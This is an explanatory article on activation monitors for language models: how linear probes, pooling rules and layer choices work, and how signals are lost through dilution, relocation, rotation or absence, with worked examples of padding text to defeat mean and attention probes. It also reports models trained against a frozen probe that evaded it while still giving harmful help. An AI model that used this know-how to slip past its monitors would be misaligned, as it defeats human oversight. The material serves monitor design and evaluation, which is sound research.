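# Evading activation monitors through the tokens and layers they ignore

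## What does an activation monitor read, and how can it lose the signal?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads activations, the internal numbers a large language model computes while processing text. It flags the text when those numbers resemble the ones that accompany a harmful request, deception or other behaviour the developers want to catch. Monitors take little compute, so developers use them as a first check on conversations, usually followed by slower, more accurate checks.

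Every activation monitor reads some parts of a model's internal state, skips others, and gives more weight to some of the parts it reads. It can therefore miss behaviour that has left a clear trace inside the model. It can also miss behaviour for reasons unrelated to where it reads, and research on evasion often depends on distinguishing these cases.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to every vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the update to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, a paper on software for running probes inside live models, describes it as the standard place to read a model's activations.

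An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Each combination of a token and a layer is a position where a monitor can read an activation. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) read activations from Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives that model 80,000 positions and about 655 million numbers. The probes read only layer 31, so they cover 1,000 of the 80,000 positions.

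A monitor can still pick up information from earlier tokens and layers that it doesn't read. Later tokens draw on earlier ones, so the last token's vector can carry a good deal about everything before it. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a study of how concepts appear inside models, relies on this when it trains probes on the last vector alone. Information also persists from layer to layer, since each layer adds to a running total called the residual stream. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns that a probe may do well at some layer only because the stream has kept what the model encoded many layers earlier.

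### From an activation to a flag

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image-recognition networks, as a way to diagnose what each layer encodes. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

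score = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the activation, a list of d numbers, w is a list of d weights, and b is a constant. Developers obtain w and b from labelled examples. Logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates harmful activations from harmless ones. A simpler method subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and uses the difference as w. In both cases w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

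An activation monitor consists of a probe, a threshold and, if it reads several tokens, a rule for combining the results, called pooling. Khatri built a complete monitor on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, after training the probe on online comments labeled for toxicity. The monitor read layer 6 at the last token of the prompt, converted the probe's score to a number between 0 and 1, and stopped the model if that number reached 0.5. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025 and the model kept writing, while an insult scored 0.991 and the monitor stopped the model after one token.

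A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Suppose a test set holds four harmful conversations, with scores of 3.1, 2.0, 0.8 and −0.5, and five harmless ones, with scores of 1.2, 0.3, −0.4, −1.0 and −2.2. With the threshold at 1.0, the monitor misses two of the four harmful conversations, a false negative rate of 50%, and flags one of the five harmless ones, a false positive rate of 20%. If the threshold is lowered to 0, the monitor catches one more harmful conversation but also flags one more harmless one, so the false negative rate falls to 25% and the false positive rate rises to 40%.

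A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The nine conversations form twenty harmful–harmless pairs, and the harmful conversation scores higher in sixteen of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their absolute values, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

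This makes AUROC convenient for comparing probes, but AUROC somewhat overstates how well a monitor works in use. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged above 0.91 across their test datasets, but when they set the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless cases, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best monitor that used a whole language model caught 55%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

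### Why developers use probes

Activation monitors are attractive because they need little extra computation. The model already computes its activations to answer, so the only additional computation is the probe itself, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe that learns how to weigh tokens uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. Having a separate model with 8 billion parameters read the same text takes about 16 billion per token, a million times as many.

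Reading more layers adds little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model would need 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They describe the probe's added computation as effectively zero.

So arithmetic is a poor reason to leave positions unread. Moving the activations is a more serious burden. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes directly on long inputs took more than ten times the resources, because so many activations had to move through memory. Getting activations out of a running model also takes time. Khatri measured this for GPT-2 on a laptop processor, where the slowdown was too small to distinguish from noise and eight small neural-network probes took about 2.7% of the time for each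 token. Khatri makes no claim about the graphics processors that serve large models, where each step is much shorter and the same probes would take a larger share of the time.

Another advantage of probes over classifiers that read finished text is that a probe can act before the model has written anything, as the one in the GPT-2 example did.

### Which positions a monitor reads, and how much each one counts

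Descriptions of monitors often conflate coverage (which positions can affect the result) with weighting (how much each of those positions counts).

A dense monitor gives every position it reads the same weight, for example by taking the mean over all tokens. A selective monitor weights positions by their content. An attention probe, for instance, learns which activations to give weight to and computes new weights for each text, while a maximum over tokens keeps only the highest score. Either kind can also be restricted, meaning that it never reads some positions, whatever they contain. A last-token probe is restricted in tokens, and a single-layer probe is restricted in layers.

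A monitor that reads only some tokens or layers can pool what it reads either selectively or densely. Kramár and colleagues' attention probes are selective over tokens, but they read only one layer from the middle of the model. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes average over all the tokens they read, but they read few. Bajwa and Poesio trained them on conversations in which the system prompt, the developer's opening instruction, told the model to be honest or deceptive. A probe that read this instruction could have learned the label from its wording, so they restricted the probes to the start of the model's reply. In one sample conversation, that was 7 tokens out of 56. Replacing the average with learned weights would not help the probe detect a signal in the other 49 tokens, because it would still not read them.

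The distinction matters for evasion. A selective monitor that gives a token almost no weight in one text might give a lot of weight to different content in the same position, whereas a token outside the monitor's coverage has no influence, whatever its content.

Reading more tokens can weaken a monitor's signal. When Bajwa and Poesio built probes for high-stakes situations, they removed the formatting tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes, so removing them strengthened the pooled signal.

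Selectivity has its own drawback, because the monitor must learn which tokens to weight as well as what to detect. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, attention pooling did slightly better than a plain mean on the development data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which tested probes that work across different models, found attention pooling consistently worse. This was partly because the rarer class had too few training examples to push the probe towards the tokens that mattered, but balancing the classes did not close the gap.

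### Four ways to lose a signal

A monitor can stop catching a behaviour for at least four reasons. These require different fixes, and a drop in the monitor's score does not show which reason applies.

| Way of losing the signal | What is going on | What a closer check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Harmless tokens swamp the signal in an average | High scores on a few tokens, a low score overall |
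| Relocation | The signal sits at other tokens or layers | A new probe fails at the old positions and works at the new ones |
| Rotation or translation | The same position encodes the signal differently | The old probe fails, and a new one at the same position works |
| Absence | The model has no such internal state | New probes fail at every position |

Only relocation moves the signal to positions that a monitor ignores. In dilution, the monitor reads the telltale token, but averaging hides its high score. If one token scores 10 and ninety-nine others score −1, the mean is −0.89, which is below a threshold of 0.

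Moving a signal to other tokens or layers mainly threatens monitors that read only some of them, though reading all of them is not complete protection. A linear probe on all layers has separate weights for each layer, so it may miss a signal that moves to a layer whose weights don't fit it. A signal can also be in an unexpected place from the start. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) probed the last token of the prompt in six models to test whether they represent the fact that they are being tested. In five of them the probes worked best from the middle layers onward, but in Nemotron3-49B they worked only in the first few layers and were near chance after that. Anyone who probed that model at the usual layer would have wrongly concluded that it had little signal.

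Rotation and translation affect the score differently. Let w be the monitor's weight vector and u the vector from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. The gap between the two classes' average scores is w · u, which is proportional to the cosine of the angle between w and u. If the two start out aligned, a 35° rotation leaves 82% of the gap and a 90° rotation leaves none. This helps explain why *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found similar AUROC on successor models whose safety direction had turned by as much as 35°.

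Translation adds the same vector c to every activation, which shifts every score by the same amount, w · c. The cases stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold can catch fewer harmful cases. If every score in the nine-conversation example fell by 2, the AUROC would still be 0.80, but the threshold of 1.0 would catch only one of the four harmful conversations. This failure would not show up in a study that reports only AUROC.

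Changes in real models are more complex than a pure rotation or shift. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, continued to train small models and found that probes fitted beforehand fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still present, since a single affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift), fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

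The same paper also describes a case where the information was actually lost. Dingeto trained a model to bring its activations closer to versions rebuilt from written explanations of them. Afterward, probes could no longer read some content they had read before, and newly trained probes could not recover it, though the model predicted text as well as before.

The signal can also be missing because the model was never in the state the monitor is meant to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a deception probe will generalise only if models use some consistent mechanism when they deceive. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) reports that probes caught a model whose harmful behaviour came with internal conflict, but almost entirely missed a model that behaved similarly without that conflict.

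Absence is the hardest of the four to establish, because a failed search may only mean that the signal has a form or location nobody has tried. Positive results can mislead too, because a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the behaviour in its training data. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers must be careful when drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

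### Three sources of the loss

A user can weaken the signal through the text alone, without changing the model or the monitor and often without seeing the score. McKenzie and colleagues tried hand-written prompts and found that a high-stakes request could receive a lower score when it was placed inside an otherwise low-stakes one. An ordinary long document can have the same effect, even when the user isn't trying to evade the monitor.

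Training that rewards a low monitor score changes the model itself. Developers may use it to make models safer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes one such attempt, which penalised activations that a harmfulness probe flagged. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the models' activations crossed its boundary and the penalty fell to zero, but the models still helped with harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probe, the models gave less harmful help, and new linear probes could still separate harmful from harmless text about as well as before training. A falling score under this kind of training may therefore mean that the model behaves better or that the monitor no longer detects harmful behaviour, and only a separate test of behaviour can show which.

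The remaining source of signal loss is ordinary change to the model that isn't aimed at the monitor. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, notes that probes need retraining when developers upgrade a model. Probes still worked on successor models in the rotation study but collapsed in Dingeto's. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a case in between, from a model in reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. The paper does not attribute the part of the loss that refitting recovered to rotation and the rest to lost information. The unrecovered signal could also have moved to another layer or taken a form that a linear probe cannot read.

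Evidence about one cause of signal loss applies to another only with caution. Ordinary training doesn't specifically push activations in the direction that defeats a given probe, whereas training against the probe's score does. A monitor is therefore more likely to keep working after a routine upgrade than after training against its score.

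## How does a monitor turn many token scores into one verdict?

A linear probe scores every token it reads, so a monitor that reads a thousand tokens has a thousand scores to compare with one threshold. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, write such a monitor as f(X) = g(φ(X)), where X holds the activations for the whole text, φ is the pooling function that summarizes them, and g is the readout, usually a linear layer, that scores the summary. They pool because each activation contains only a compressed and filtered version of the text before it, so a summary of many positions can recover information that no single position retains.

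Some monitors score each token and then pool the scores, while others pool the activations and then score the result. The order makes no difference when a monitor averages linear scores, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average activation, but it matters when the monitor takes a maximum. McKenzie and colleagues take the highest token score. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, take the largest value of each activation dimension across all tokens and score the resulting vector. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also pools before scoring.

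Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the probe's weights are 1 and −1 with a bias of 0. Two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) score 3 and −3, so the highest token score is 3. Taking the maximum of each number separately gives (3, 3), which matches neither token and scores 0. The formulas below pool scores, where z_j = w · x_j + b is the score of token j in a text of n tokens.

### Last token, mean and maximum

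A last-token probe uses only the final score:

score = z_n

Taking the verdict from a single token depends on the model having carried the relevant information forward to that token. To make this more likely, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, appended a question about whether the input contained harmful biological information and read the activation at the end of the question. This "suffix probe" did about as well as their best probe that pooled over tokens. But the model has to process the added question, which they estimated takes roughly 3% of the model's own computation, compared with about 0.1% for an ordinary probe.

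A mean probe averages all the scores:

score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n) / n

Each token has a weight of 1/n, which makes the mean prone to dilution in long texts.

A maximum keeps only the highest score:

score = max(z₁, …, z_n)

Adding text can raise the maximum token score but never lower it, so the maximum is immune to dilution. However, every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, the monitor would flag about 1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 100,000. Scores of neighbouring tokens aren't independent in practice, so these figures only illustrate how the problem grows with length.

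None of these rules is best for every task. McKenzie and colleagues found that the last token did consistently poorly at detecting high-stakes conversations, where the judgement often depends on the whole text. The maximum nearly matched their better probes on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words revealed the stakes. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) got its best results from the last token when detecting environmental topics, and from the maximum when detecting social and governance topics. In a comparison of probes published in 2025, the research group EleutherAI found that the mean usually beat the last token on one collection of datasets and usually lost to it on another.

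### Rolling means and moving averages

A rolling mean averages the scores in a short window, and the monitor keeps the highest average from any window. For a window of T tokens:

score = max over i of (z_i + z_{i+1} + … + z_{i+T−1}) / T

Text outside the window can't lower the average score of a passage inside it, and one token can't raise the average much unless its score is extreme. McKenzie and colleagues, who introduced the rule for activation probes, used a window of 40 tokens, while Kramár and colleagues used 10.

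An exponential moving average does a similar job without a fixed window. It starts at zero and updates with each token:

e_t = α z_t + (1 − α) e_{t−1}

The monitor's score is the highest value that the moving average e_t reaches. Each new token multiplies the weight of every earlier token by 1 − α. With α = 0.5, the newest token has half the weight and the latest four together have 94%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues adopted this rule because a mean over a long input can hide a small amount of harmful content. They trained the probe with an ordinary mean and used the moving average only when running the trained probe. They also converted each token's score to a number between 0 and 1 before averaging, which limits how much any one token can contribute. Kramár and colleagues averaged the raw scores instead.

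### Attention probes and MultiMax

An attention probe learns two vectors. The query vector q determines how much each token counts, and the value vector v determines what the token contributes to the score. The probe multiplies each activation by q to get an attention logit, then converts the logits into weights that add up to 1:

a_j = exp(q · x_j) / (exp(q · x₁) + … + exp(q · x_n))

score = a₁(v · x₁) + a₂(v · x₂) + … + a_n(v · x_n)

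A harmful token therefore needs both a high value and a high attention logit to have much effect on the probe's result. McKenzie and colleagues show this with two requests. In one, "launder" and "money" had high values and high attention, and the probe classified the request as high-stakes. In the other, "jammer" had a high value, but "research" and "purposes" received the most attention, and the probe classified the request as low-stakes.

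McKenzie and colleagues also tested a simpler version, the softmax probe, which gives a token with score z_j a weight proportional to exp(z_j / φ). They set the temperature φ to 5. A very low temperature brings the result close to the maximum token score, and a very high one brings it close to the mean. Because the same vector determines both the scores and the weights, this probe can't learn to ignore a token that scores high for the wrong reason.

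Attention probes can have several heads, each with its own query and value, and add up their results. In EleutherAI's tests, probes with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling on the collection where mean pooling was strong, while results with one head were mixed. EleutherAI's probes also learn a bias that can favour later tokens, and an infinitely strong bias would turn them into last-token probes. Yet they weren't clearly better than last-token probes on the collection that favoured the last token. Training doesn't always find the best pooling rule that a probe can represent.

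MultiMax, from Kramár and colleagues, replaces each head's weighted average with a maximum:

score = max_j(v₁ · y_j) + max_j(v₂ · y_j) + … + max_j(v_H · y_j)

Here H is the number of heads and y_j is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it. Each head's maximum can come from a different token. With two heads, if one's highest value is 2 at token 12 and the other's is 1.5 at token 700, the score is 3.5, however much text lies between them. Harmless text can't dilute the score, but it can raise it by raising any of the H maxima.

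Kramár and colleagues also arrived at the design by automated search. They gave an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 designs, and they selected two for further tests. Both relied on maxima over tokens, and the later one also used minima.

The probe chosen for further experiments combines attention with windows. Each of its ten heads takes an attention-weighted average within every ten-token window, and the probe then takes the maximum over windows. The weights add up to 1 within each window, so tokens outside a window don't reduce the weights inside it.

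### One example under every rule

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a text contains ten consecutive harmful tokens that score +5 each, while all its other tokens score −0.5. The attention probe gives the harmful tokens a logit of 3 and the others a logit of 0. The table shows the results for a text of 50 tokens and one of 1,000. The last column is for a harmless text of 50 tokens in which one token happens to score +6 and the rest score −0.5.

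| Pooling rule | Harmful passage, 50 tokens | Harmful passage, 1,000 tokens | Harmless text with one +6 token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, if harmless | −0.5 (missed) | −0.5 (missed) | −0.5 |
| Mean | 0.6 (flagged) | −0.445 (missed) | −0.37 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | 1.86 (flagged) | −0.34 (missed) | −0.05 |
| Attention, one head | 4.09 (flagged) | 0.43 (missed) | 1.39 or −0.37, depending on the query |
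| Maximum, or MultiMax with one head | 5 (flagged) | 5 (flagged) | 6 (false alarm) |
| Rolling mean, 10 tokens | 5 (flagged) | 5 (flagged) | 0.15 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.99 (flagged) | 4.99 (flagged) | 2.75 (false alarm) |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | 3.1 (flagged) | 3.1 (flagged) | 0.15 |

The moving averages in the table assume that the average had settled at −0.5 before the high scores began.

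For the short text, the mean is (10 × 5 − 40 × 0.5) / 50 = 0.6. For the long one, it is (10 × 5 − 990 × 0.5) / 1,000 = −0.445. The mean drops below the threshold once the text is longer than 55 tokens.

Defeating the attention probe takes more harmless text. A logit of 3 gives each harmful token e³ ≈ 20.1 times the weight of a harmless one, so the ten together weigh as much as 201 harmless tokens. They have 83% of the total weight in the short text but only 17% in the long text. The score falls below the threshold at 914 tokens.

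In general, if each harmful token has r times the weight of a harmless one, the monitor can catch this passage among up to 45r harmless tokens. Since r is the exponential of the gap between logits, the gap needed grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A gap of about 10 is enough for a million tokens. Attention pooling can therefore work on very long texts, but the probe must learn a large enough gap, and short training examples hardly require one. In a 50-token text, the same ten tokens are easy to catch with a gap of 3, or even with no gap.

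The +6 token shows the advantage of a separate query. If the probe has learned to give that token a logit of 0, the probe's score stays at −0.37. If the token gets a logit of 3, the score rises to 1.39 and causes a false alarm. Taking the maximum doesn't reduce the token's effect at all, and the moving average with α = 0.5 doesn't reduce it enough, because half of the +6 goes straight into the result.

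The rolling mean does well in all three cases partly because its window is exactly as long as the harmful passage. With a 40-token window, the passage would score 0.875, and with any window longer than 55 tokens, the monitor would miss it. The rolling mean also relies on high scores being close together, whereas the mean, the maximum and this attention probe are unaffected by where those scores occur in the text.

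### Using a different rule from the one in training

Developers sometimes train a probe with one pooling rule and use another afterwards, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did with the moving average. This can adapt a probe to longer inputs with little extra work, but it doesn't always succeed. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token did worse in all six comparisons when the researchers scored every token with it and kept the maximum. On truthfulness, AUROC fell by as much as 0.10. They point out that this doesn't show the maximum is a bad rule in itself, since they didn't test directions fitted to all the tokens. A probe trained only on last tokens has had no training on harmless tokens in the middle of a text, and a single one that scores too high can raise the maximum.

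Kramár and colleagues got a less clear-cut result when they applied the MultiMax rule to their windowed attention probe at test time. Overall error was slightly lower than with the original rule, but results varied much more between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. They therefore chose the version that used the same rule in training and testing for further experiments.

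### Combining layers

Besides deciding how to pool over tokens, a monitor's designers must choose which layers it reads. The simplest choice is a single layer near the middle of the model, which Kramár and colleagues used for their probes. McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by testing probes at different layers on held-out training data.

Another option is to join the activations from several layers into one long vector for each token. The linear score then becomes a sum with separate weights for every layer:

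z_t = w₁ · x_{t,1} + w₂ · x_{t,2} + … + w_L · x_{t,L} + b

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on all the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In a fixed set of attempts to get around the model's safeguards, about 1.4% succeeded against this probe, and probes on fewer layers did consistently worse. The drawback of using all layers is mostly in training. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving a single layer's activations to disk and reusing them for every new probe design, since the files are small enough. With all layers, the files grow in proportion to the number of layers, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recommend recomputing the activations during training.

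Meyoyan and Del Corro instead pool twice. They first summarise the tokens within each layer as one vector, then pool the layer summaries into a single vector for a linear classifier:

v_ℓ = pool over tokens (x_{1,ℓ}, …, x_{n,ℓ})

v = pool over layers (v₀, v₁, …, v_L)

Layer 0 is the input embedding, each token's vector before the first layer changes it. They compared three pooling methods, using the same one in both steps. Direct pooling takes a mean or maximum. A "scoring gate" learns a weight for each token or layer, much as an attention probe does. Self-attention, the most elaborate method, compares the tokens or layers with one another before pooling them. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labelled for toxicity, these methods had F1 scores of 73.5, 80.5 and 84.5 respectively with Llama-3.2-3B. F1 combines the share of toxic prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct.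 The order was the same on two larger models. Since the method changed in both steps at once, the results don't show how much of the gain came from better weighting of layers.

The scoring gate can give no token more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another, because it computes a token's logit as tanh(w · x), which always lies between −1 and 1. This limit matters for long texts. Even at the maximum ratio, the ten-token passage in the example above would keep the score positive with at most 332 harmless tokens, and the 1,000-token text would score −0.12. The same limit applies to layers. In a model with 28 layers plus the input embedding, no layer can receive more than 21% of the weight, so the gate would dilute a signal that appeared in only one layer, even after it had learned which one.

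A probe on the joined layer vector can detect a concept that points in different directions at different layers, but it may miss a signal that moves to a new layer. Direct pooling and the gate instead give one classifier a blend of all the layers. That classifier can detect a signal at a new layer if that layer encodes it similarly, but signals that the layers encode differently may blur together or cancel out.

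### Scoring text as it appears

A streaming monitor checks the text while the model is still writing and can stop it at any token. Most pooling rules suit this well. A mean, a maximum and a moving average each need only a number or two in memory, and a rolling mean needs the latest T scores. Attention probes might seem to require a fresh calculation over the whole text for every token, but Kramár and colleagues show that they don't. For each head, the monitor stores the current weighted average A and the total weight so far, Z. When a token arrives with attention logit s and value v, the update is:

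Z_new = Z + e^s

A_new = A + (e^s / Z_new)(v − A)

As Z grows, each new token moves the average less. The order of the tokens changes the scores along the way but not the final score. If the ten harmful tokens come first in the text of 1,000 tokens, the attention score is 5 after ten tokens and gradually falls to 0.43. If they come last, it starts near −0.5 and never rises above 0.43. A monitor that checks the score after every token catches the first text and misses the second. Checking after every token amounts to taking the maximum score over time, whatever rule produces the scores.

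This makes training harder, because the labels usually apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one turns harmful. The paragraph is labelled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other. If training penalises errors equally at every token, the probe's best prediction there is a 50% chance of harm, which is a score of 0. The probe learns to score harmless text as possibly harmful because some conversations that start that way turn harmful later.

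Cunningham, Wei and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They smoothed the scores by averaging each one with those of the 15 tokens before it:

s_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

One token with an unusually high score then has much less effect, while a harmful passage that scores high for many tokens in a row still stands out.

They also changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The usual loss for one token, ℓ_t, is large when the probe confidently predicts the wrong label. Instead of averaging these losses equally, they gave each token a weight that rises with its smoothed score:

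loss = Σ_t w_t ℓ_t, where w_t = exp(s_t / τ) / Σ_u exp(s_u / τ)

The temperature τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The weights apply to the losses, whereas the softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues uses similar weights to combine the scores themselves.

Suppose a harmful conversation has 100 harmless positions that score −3, followed by 10 harmful ones that score +5. Averaging the loss equally over all positions gives 2.77, because the conversation is labeled "harmful" and the 100 low scores are penalized even though they are correct. Under the weighted loss, those positions have only 0.3% of the weight, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring them low, and the loss is 0.017.

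A harmless conversation of the same length might score +5 at one position and −3 at the rest. Averaging the loss equally across positions gives only 0.09, so the mistake barely counts. The weighted loss puts 96% of the weight on that position and comes to 4.83. This large penalty fits how the monitor is used, since a single flag can block everything that follows. Weighting by the score's absolute value wouldn't work, because confident low scores in the harmless opening would again count as serious errors.

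Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it further. In deployment they replaced the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number. They hadn't tried the exponential moving average in training.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that the weighted loss still gives a few high scores too much influence. It behaves much like a maximum, and an expert's legitimate question about biology or chemistry can contain the same terms as a dangerous one. They keep the 16-token windows but train on the average score of the eight highest-scoring windows. They also penalize uneven scores, but only in harmless conversations, because the evidence in a harmful one may be spread over separate passages.

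A single short passage can supply all eight of the averaged windows, because a new window starts at every token and one token can fall in sixteen of them. In the worked example, the ten harmful tokens would score 2.89 under this rule and the stray +6 token would score −0.09, so most of the protection against the stray token comes from the 16-token smoothing. On chemistry questions, the change in pooling alone added a modest 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points across three models, measured with a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. On one of them, Llama 3.1, the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs.

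## Where in a model does the telltale information sit?

A pooling rule can only combine information that the activations contain. Because later tokens draw on earlier ones, a monitor may detect a harmful request from the activations at later tokens alone, but this depends on where the model copies the information and in what form.

### How information moves between tokens and layers

Each layer updates a token's vector in two steps. In the attention step, the model gives a weight to the token itself and to every earlier token, then adds a weighted sum of information from all of them to the token's vector. The feed-forward step adds a further update, which depends on that one vector alone. For token i:

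after attention: x_i′ = x_i + Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij M x_j

after feed-forward: x_i″ = x_i′ + f(x_i′)

The weights a_ij add up to 1, and the matrix M determines which part of each vector the model copies and in what form. Real models run many of these attention operations in every layer, each with its own weights and matrix, and also rescale the vectors.

Information moves only forward through the text and upward through the layers. Suppose a model with 80 layers processes a prompt of 100 tokens and first represents the request as dangerous at token 20, in layer 5. That information can appear at token 20 from layer 5 upward and at later tokens from layer 6 upward, which covers 6,076 of the 8,000 positions. The other 1,924 can't contain it, so no probe can detect it there.

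When attention copies information to a later token, the copy tends to be weaker than the original. If a token scores +5 on a probe and a later token gives it 20% of its attention, the later token's score rises by 1, provided that M preserves the direction the probe reads. If M rotates that direction, the probe's score for the copy will be wrong. The original usually stays readable because it remains in the residual stream.

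Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) show in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* how quickly the copying happens. They gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a wrong answer planted in an earlier step, and trained probes to detect the mistake. The last token was the same with or without the mistake, so a last-token probe scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at layer 0, before any attention. After one layer, its AUROC rose by about 0.4.

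A probe on the mean of all tokens already reached about 0.91 at layer 0. Tokens have not yet exchanged any information there, so the probe can only have picked up the digits and units of the wrong answer. A high score from a mean probe in an early layer may therefore reflect only the wording of the text, not anything the model has computed.

### Last-token and mean readings compared

Several studies have compared these two readings on the same data. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested truthfulness on answers to trick questions and sentiment on 2,000 online reviews, using models from three families. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained probes for 17 concepts, such as weapons and self-harm, on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives AUROC.

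| What the probe detects | Model | Last token | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in an earlier step (Goel and colleagues) | Four models, one in two modes | 0.985–0.994 | 0.980–0.997 |
| Truthfulness (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*) | Three models | 0.957–0.969 | 0.941–0.956 |
| Sentiment (same study) | Three models | 0.968–0.983 | 0.983–0.991 |
| A concept in the prompt (Ramnauth and Scassellati) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 | 0.919 |
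| Whether the prompt is a test (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*) | Nemotron3-49B, middle layers | about 0.5 | about 0.3 |

The concept scores are averages over all layers, which makes them look worse than the rows above, where the researchers used a good layer.

For the planted mistakes, the two readings never differed by more than 0.005, so either would work equally well in a monitor. Averaging made truthfulness slightly harder to detect and sentiment slightly easier, although the gains for sentiment were not statistically significant. Averaging likely helps with sentiment because, as the paper suggests, a reviewer's opinion is spread over the whole review.

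Whether an answer is true depends on a few words. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) traced the truthfulness signal while models wrote their answers. The signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the text went on, and peaked at the tokens that contained the answer itself. It rose again toward the end of the text but stayed below that peak, so a probe that read only the last token would have detected a weaker signal.

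*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to last-token probes because a claim can become true or false before the last token. In "Boston is in the US.", this happens at "US", so a probe on the final period works only if the model carries that signal forward. The paper also found that such probes give high-confidence classifications on tokens that come before there is any claim to classify. This may help explain why truthfulness probes fitted at the last token did worse when the highest-scoring token decided the result.

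### A concept that the model has orders to avoid

Ramnauth and Scassellati were mainly interested in what happens inside a model when it is told not to mention a concept. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment and told it not to mention white bears. Such instructions reduced explicit mentions to zero. They then compared the probes' outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the outputs when the same request made no reference to the concept.

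At the last token, the output was higher by up to 0.28, at layer 3, and the difference faded in deeper layers. When the output was averaged over all tokens, the difference reached 0.63 at layer 1 and stayed high across nearly the whole network. At the tokens associated with the concept, it peaked at 0.81. Probes are commonly placed on the last token in the middle of the model, where they would have missed most of the signal still present at other tokens.

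The probes' outputs rise partly because the instruction contains the words "white bear", and those tokens stay in the average at every layer. The outputs still rose when the researchers described the animal without naming it, most strongly at layer 32, the last one, so the probes weren't just matching words. But the description is also part of the prompt. The experiment shows that information about a forbidden topic persists in the model. Ramnauth and Scassellati add that it doesn't show what role this information plays in the model's reply.

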